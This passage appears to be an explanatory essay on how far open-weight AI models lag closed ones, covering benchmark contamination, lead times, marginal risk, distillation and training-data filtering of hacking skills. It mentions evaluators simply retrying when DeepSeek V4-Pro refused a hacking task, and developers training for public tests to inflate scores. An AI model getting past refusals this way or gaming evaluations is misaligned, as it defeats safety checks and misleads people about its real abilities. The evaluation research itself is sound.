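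The questions in a public test can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can also train the model on exercises that closely resemble them. Both raise the model's score more than its usefulness. Closed developers can also train for tests, but a company that depends on benchmark rankings for attention has more reason to. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do.

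The gap may be even larger in everyday work, because closed developers have more business customers and so see more of what goes wrong in real use. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products built around it.

The figure of 8 to 10 months could be somewhat too high because private tests have problems that work against open models. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some private tests are also less private for closed developers, since OpenAI has had access to part of the mathematics test FrontierMath. And if testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass a step early by luck.

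All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have finished but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before launching it. Unreleased models matter when comparing laboratories' abilities, but they matter less to how capabilities spread because customers can't use them.

### Lead time

The open-closed gap compares an open model with earlier closed ones. To see what a release adds to the supply of open models, researchers need its lead time:

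lead time = date of the next open model of equal capability − date of this release

If an equally capable open model already exists, the lead time is zero.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and the model scored 128.1 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. An updated Mistral Large 2, which scored 128.5, came out 118 days later, on 18 November, but its licence ruled out commercial use. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 132.3, came out on 26 December, 156 days after Llama. Llama's lead was therefore at most 118 days for researchers and 156 days for businesses.

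The lead time may have been much shorter. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama. Cloutier and colleagues placed it close to GPT-4o, which narrowly beat Llama on Epoch's index. If Qwen2.5-72B was as good as Llama, the lead time was about two months, but the scores are too close to tell because each is uncertain by several points.

A release's lead time may also differ from how far it brought open access forward, because the release may affect when the next model comes out. Llama 3.1 brought access forward by more than its lead time if it helped a rival finish sooner, but by less if it persuaded another developer to cancel a similar model.

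Muse Spark Open had no lead time at the open frontier, because Meta published it 80 days after the weights of Kimi K3 and 58 days after those of GLM-5.3, both stronger models. It was, however, better than any American open model before it. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any Western one before Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam. For people who use only American models, the lead time was at most 47 days, because Ergo was the leading American open model when its weights came out on 1 December.

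Lambert also observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of similar size and performance. Muse Spark Open could therefore bring an existing capability to many more people. Some of them would otherwise have paid for a closed model, and others would have gone without.

### Marginal risk and the joint effect

Kapoor and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that the risk of misuse from an open model should be judged by how much it exceeds the risk already posed by closed models and existing tools such as web search. They called this difference marginal risk and found that researchers had too little evidence to measure it for most kinds of misuse. On this view, another release adds little risk if criminals can already download an equally capable model.

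Comparisons between open and closed models need to measure the specific dangerous capability, because two models with the same overall score could differ in what an attacker could do with them. GLM-5.2, for example, was 4 months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks but nearly 7 months behind on its simulated networks. Even a closed model with the same capability is not fully equivalent to an open one, because its developer can monitor use and ban customers. AISI found few such obstacles in open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers tried again. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5.

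A more basic objection is that if every developer reasons this way, none of them counts their combined effect. Suppose developers A, B and C publish equally capable open models on 1 January, 1 February and 1 March, and another developer publishes the next such model a year after A's. If only A withholds its model, the public waits one month. If only B or only C withholds its model, there is no delay. If all three withhold their models, the public waits twelve months. The separate effects add up to one month, so the developers leave eleven months of the combined effect out of their calculations.

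If each release is only slightly stronger than the one before, each looks safe compared with what is already available, even if the final model is far more dangerous than the first.

A company that cannot influence its rivals is still right to say that withholding its own model would achieve little. But a government setting a rule for all developers, or developers negotiating an agreement, should count the joint effect. If A's decision would lead B and C to follow, A is responsible for much more than one month. The risk a single developer should attribute to its own release therefore depends partly on whether there is a norm of release or of caution.

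The delay before open models catch up with closed ones is useful only if defenders use it. AISI describes it as a preparation period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Delangue's argument is strongest for software that one company can repair for everybody, while Papadatos' is stronger when each organisation must install the repair itself.

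### Distillation and its disputed scale

Open models depend partly on closed ones through distillation, because learning from a stronger model's answers takes less compute than finding them by trial and error, and can give better results. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model both ways. The version trained on about 800,000 examples made with R1 solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the version trained by trial and error solved 47%.

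DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that experiment, but American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed models in violation of their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including more than 3.4 million by Moonshot.

These numbers are better evidence of an attempt to copy Claude than of the attempt's effect. If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 17 billion tokens, equal to roughly 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion on which it trained Kimi K2. But a good worked answer can teach a model far more than an ordinary web page of the same length, and 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve Qwen2.5-32B.

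Interconnects argues that distillation improves open models only slightly and is becoming harder. Competitors could train on a model's full answers when its main product was text, but agents learn from simulated workplaces and carefully designed tasks that developers never show to customers. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot's progress on data, algorithms, architecture, tools and training environments. It estimates that K3 cut the gap to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from a debated 6 to 9.

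The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat supports this view. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 around 1 September, and Moonshot announced a model of the same level 53 days later. That left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result, although Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models.

An open model that overtook the closed ones on private tests would be better evidence that open developers don't rely mainly on distillation, since a model that learns mainly by copying another will rarely surpass it. Until that happens, distillation remains a plausible partial explanation of why open models stay a few months behind. If distillation is an important reason, closed developers spread their capabilities just by selling access to their models, and open models would improve more slowly if closed developers stopped releasing better ones.

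### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training

A developer can also try to limit certain capabilities in a model before publishing its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company did so by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

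Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned, while a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biology that could help someone make weapons. Their models resisted relearning this material when trained on 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

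Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge. A programmer who can find and repair a flaw has most of the skills needed to exploit it, so removing all of them would make a model worse at coding and less useful to defenders. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

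Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, within the 4 to 7 month gap that AISI had measured in July. The gap might have been smaller without the filter, but testers had no unfiltered version for comparison. Any delay the filter caused will end when another developer publishes an equally strong model without one, so the filter's value depends largely on whether DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba follow Moonshot's example.
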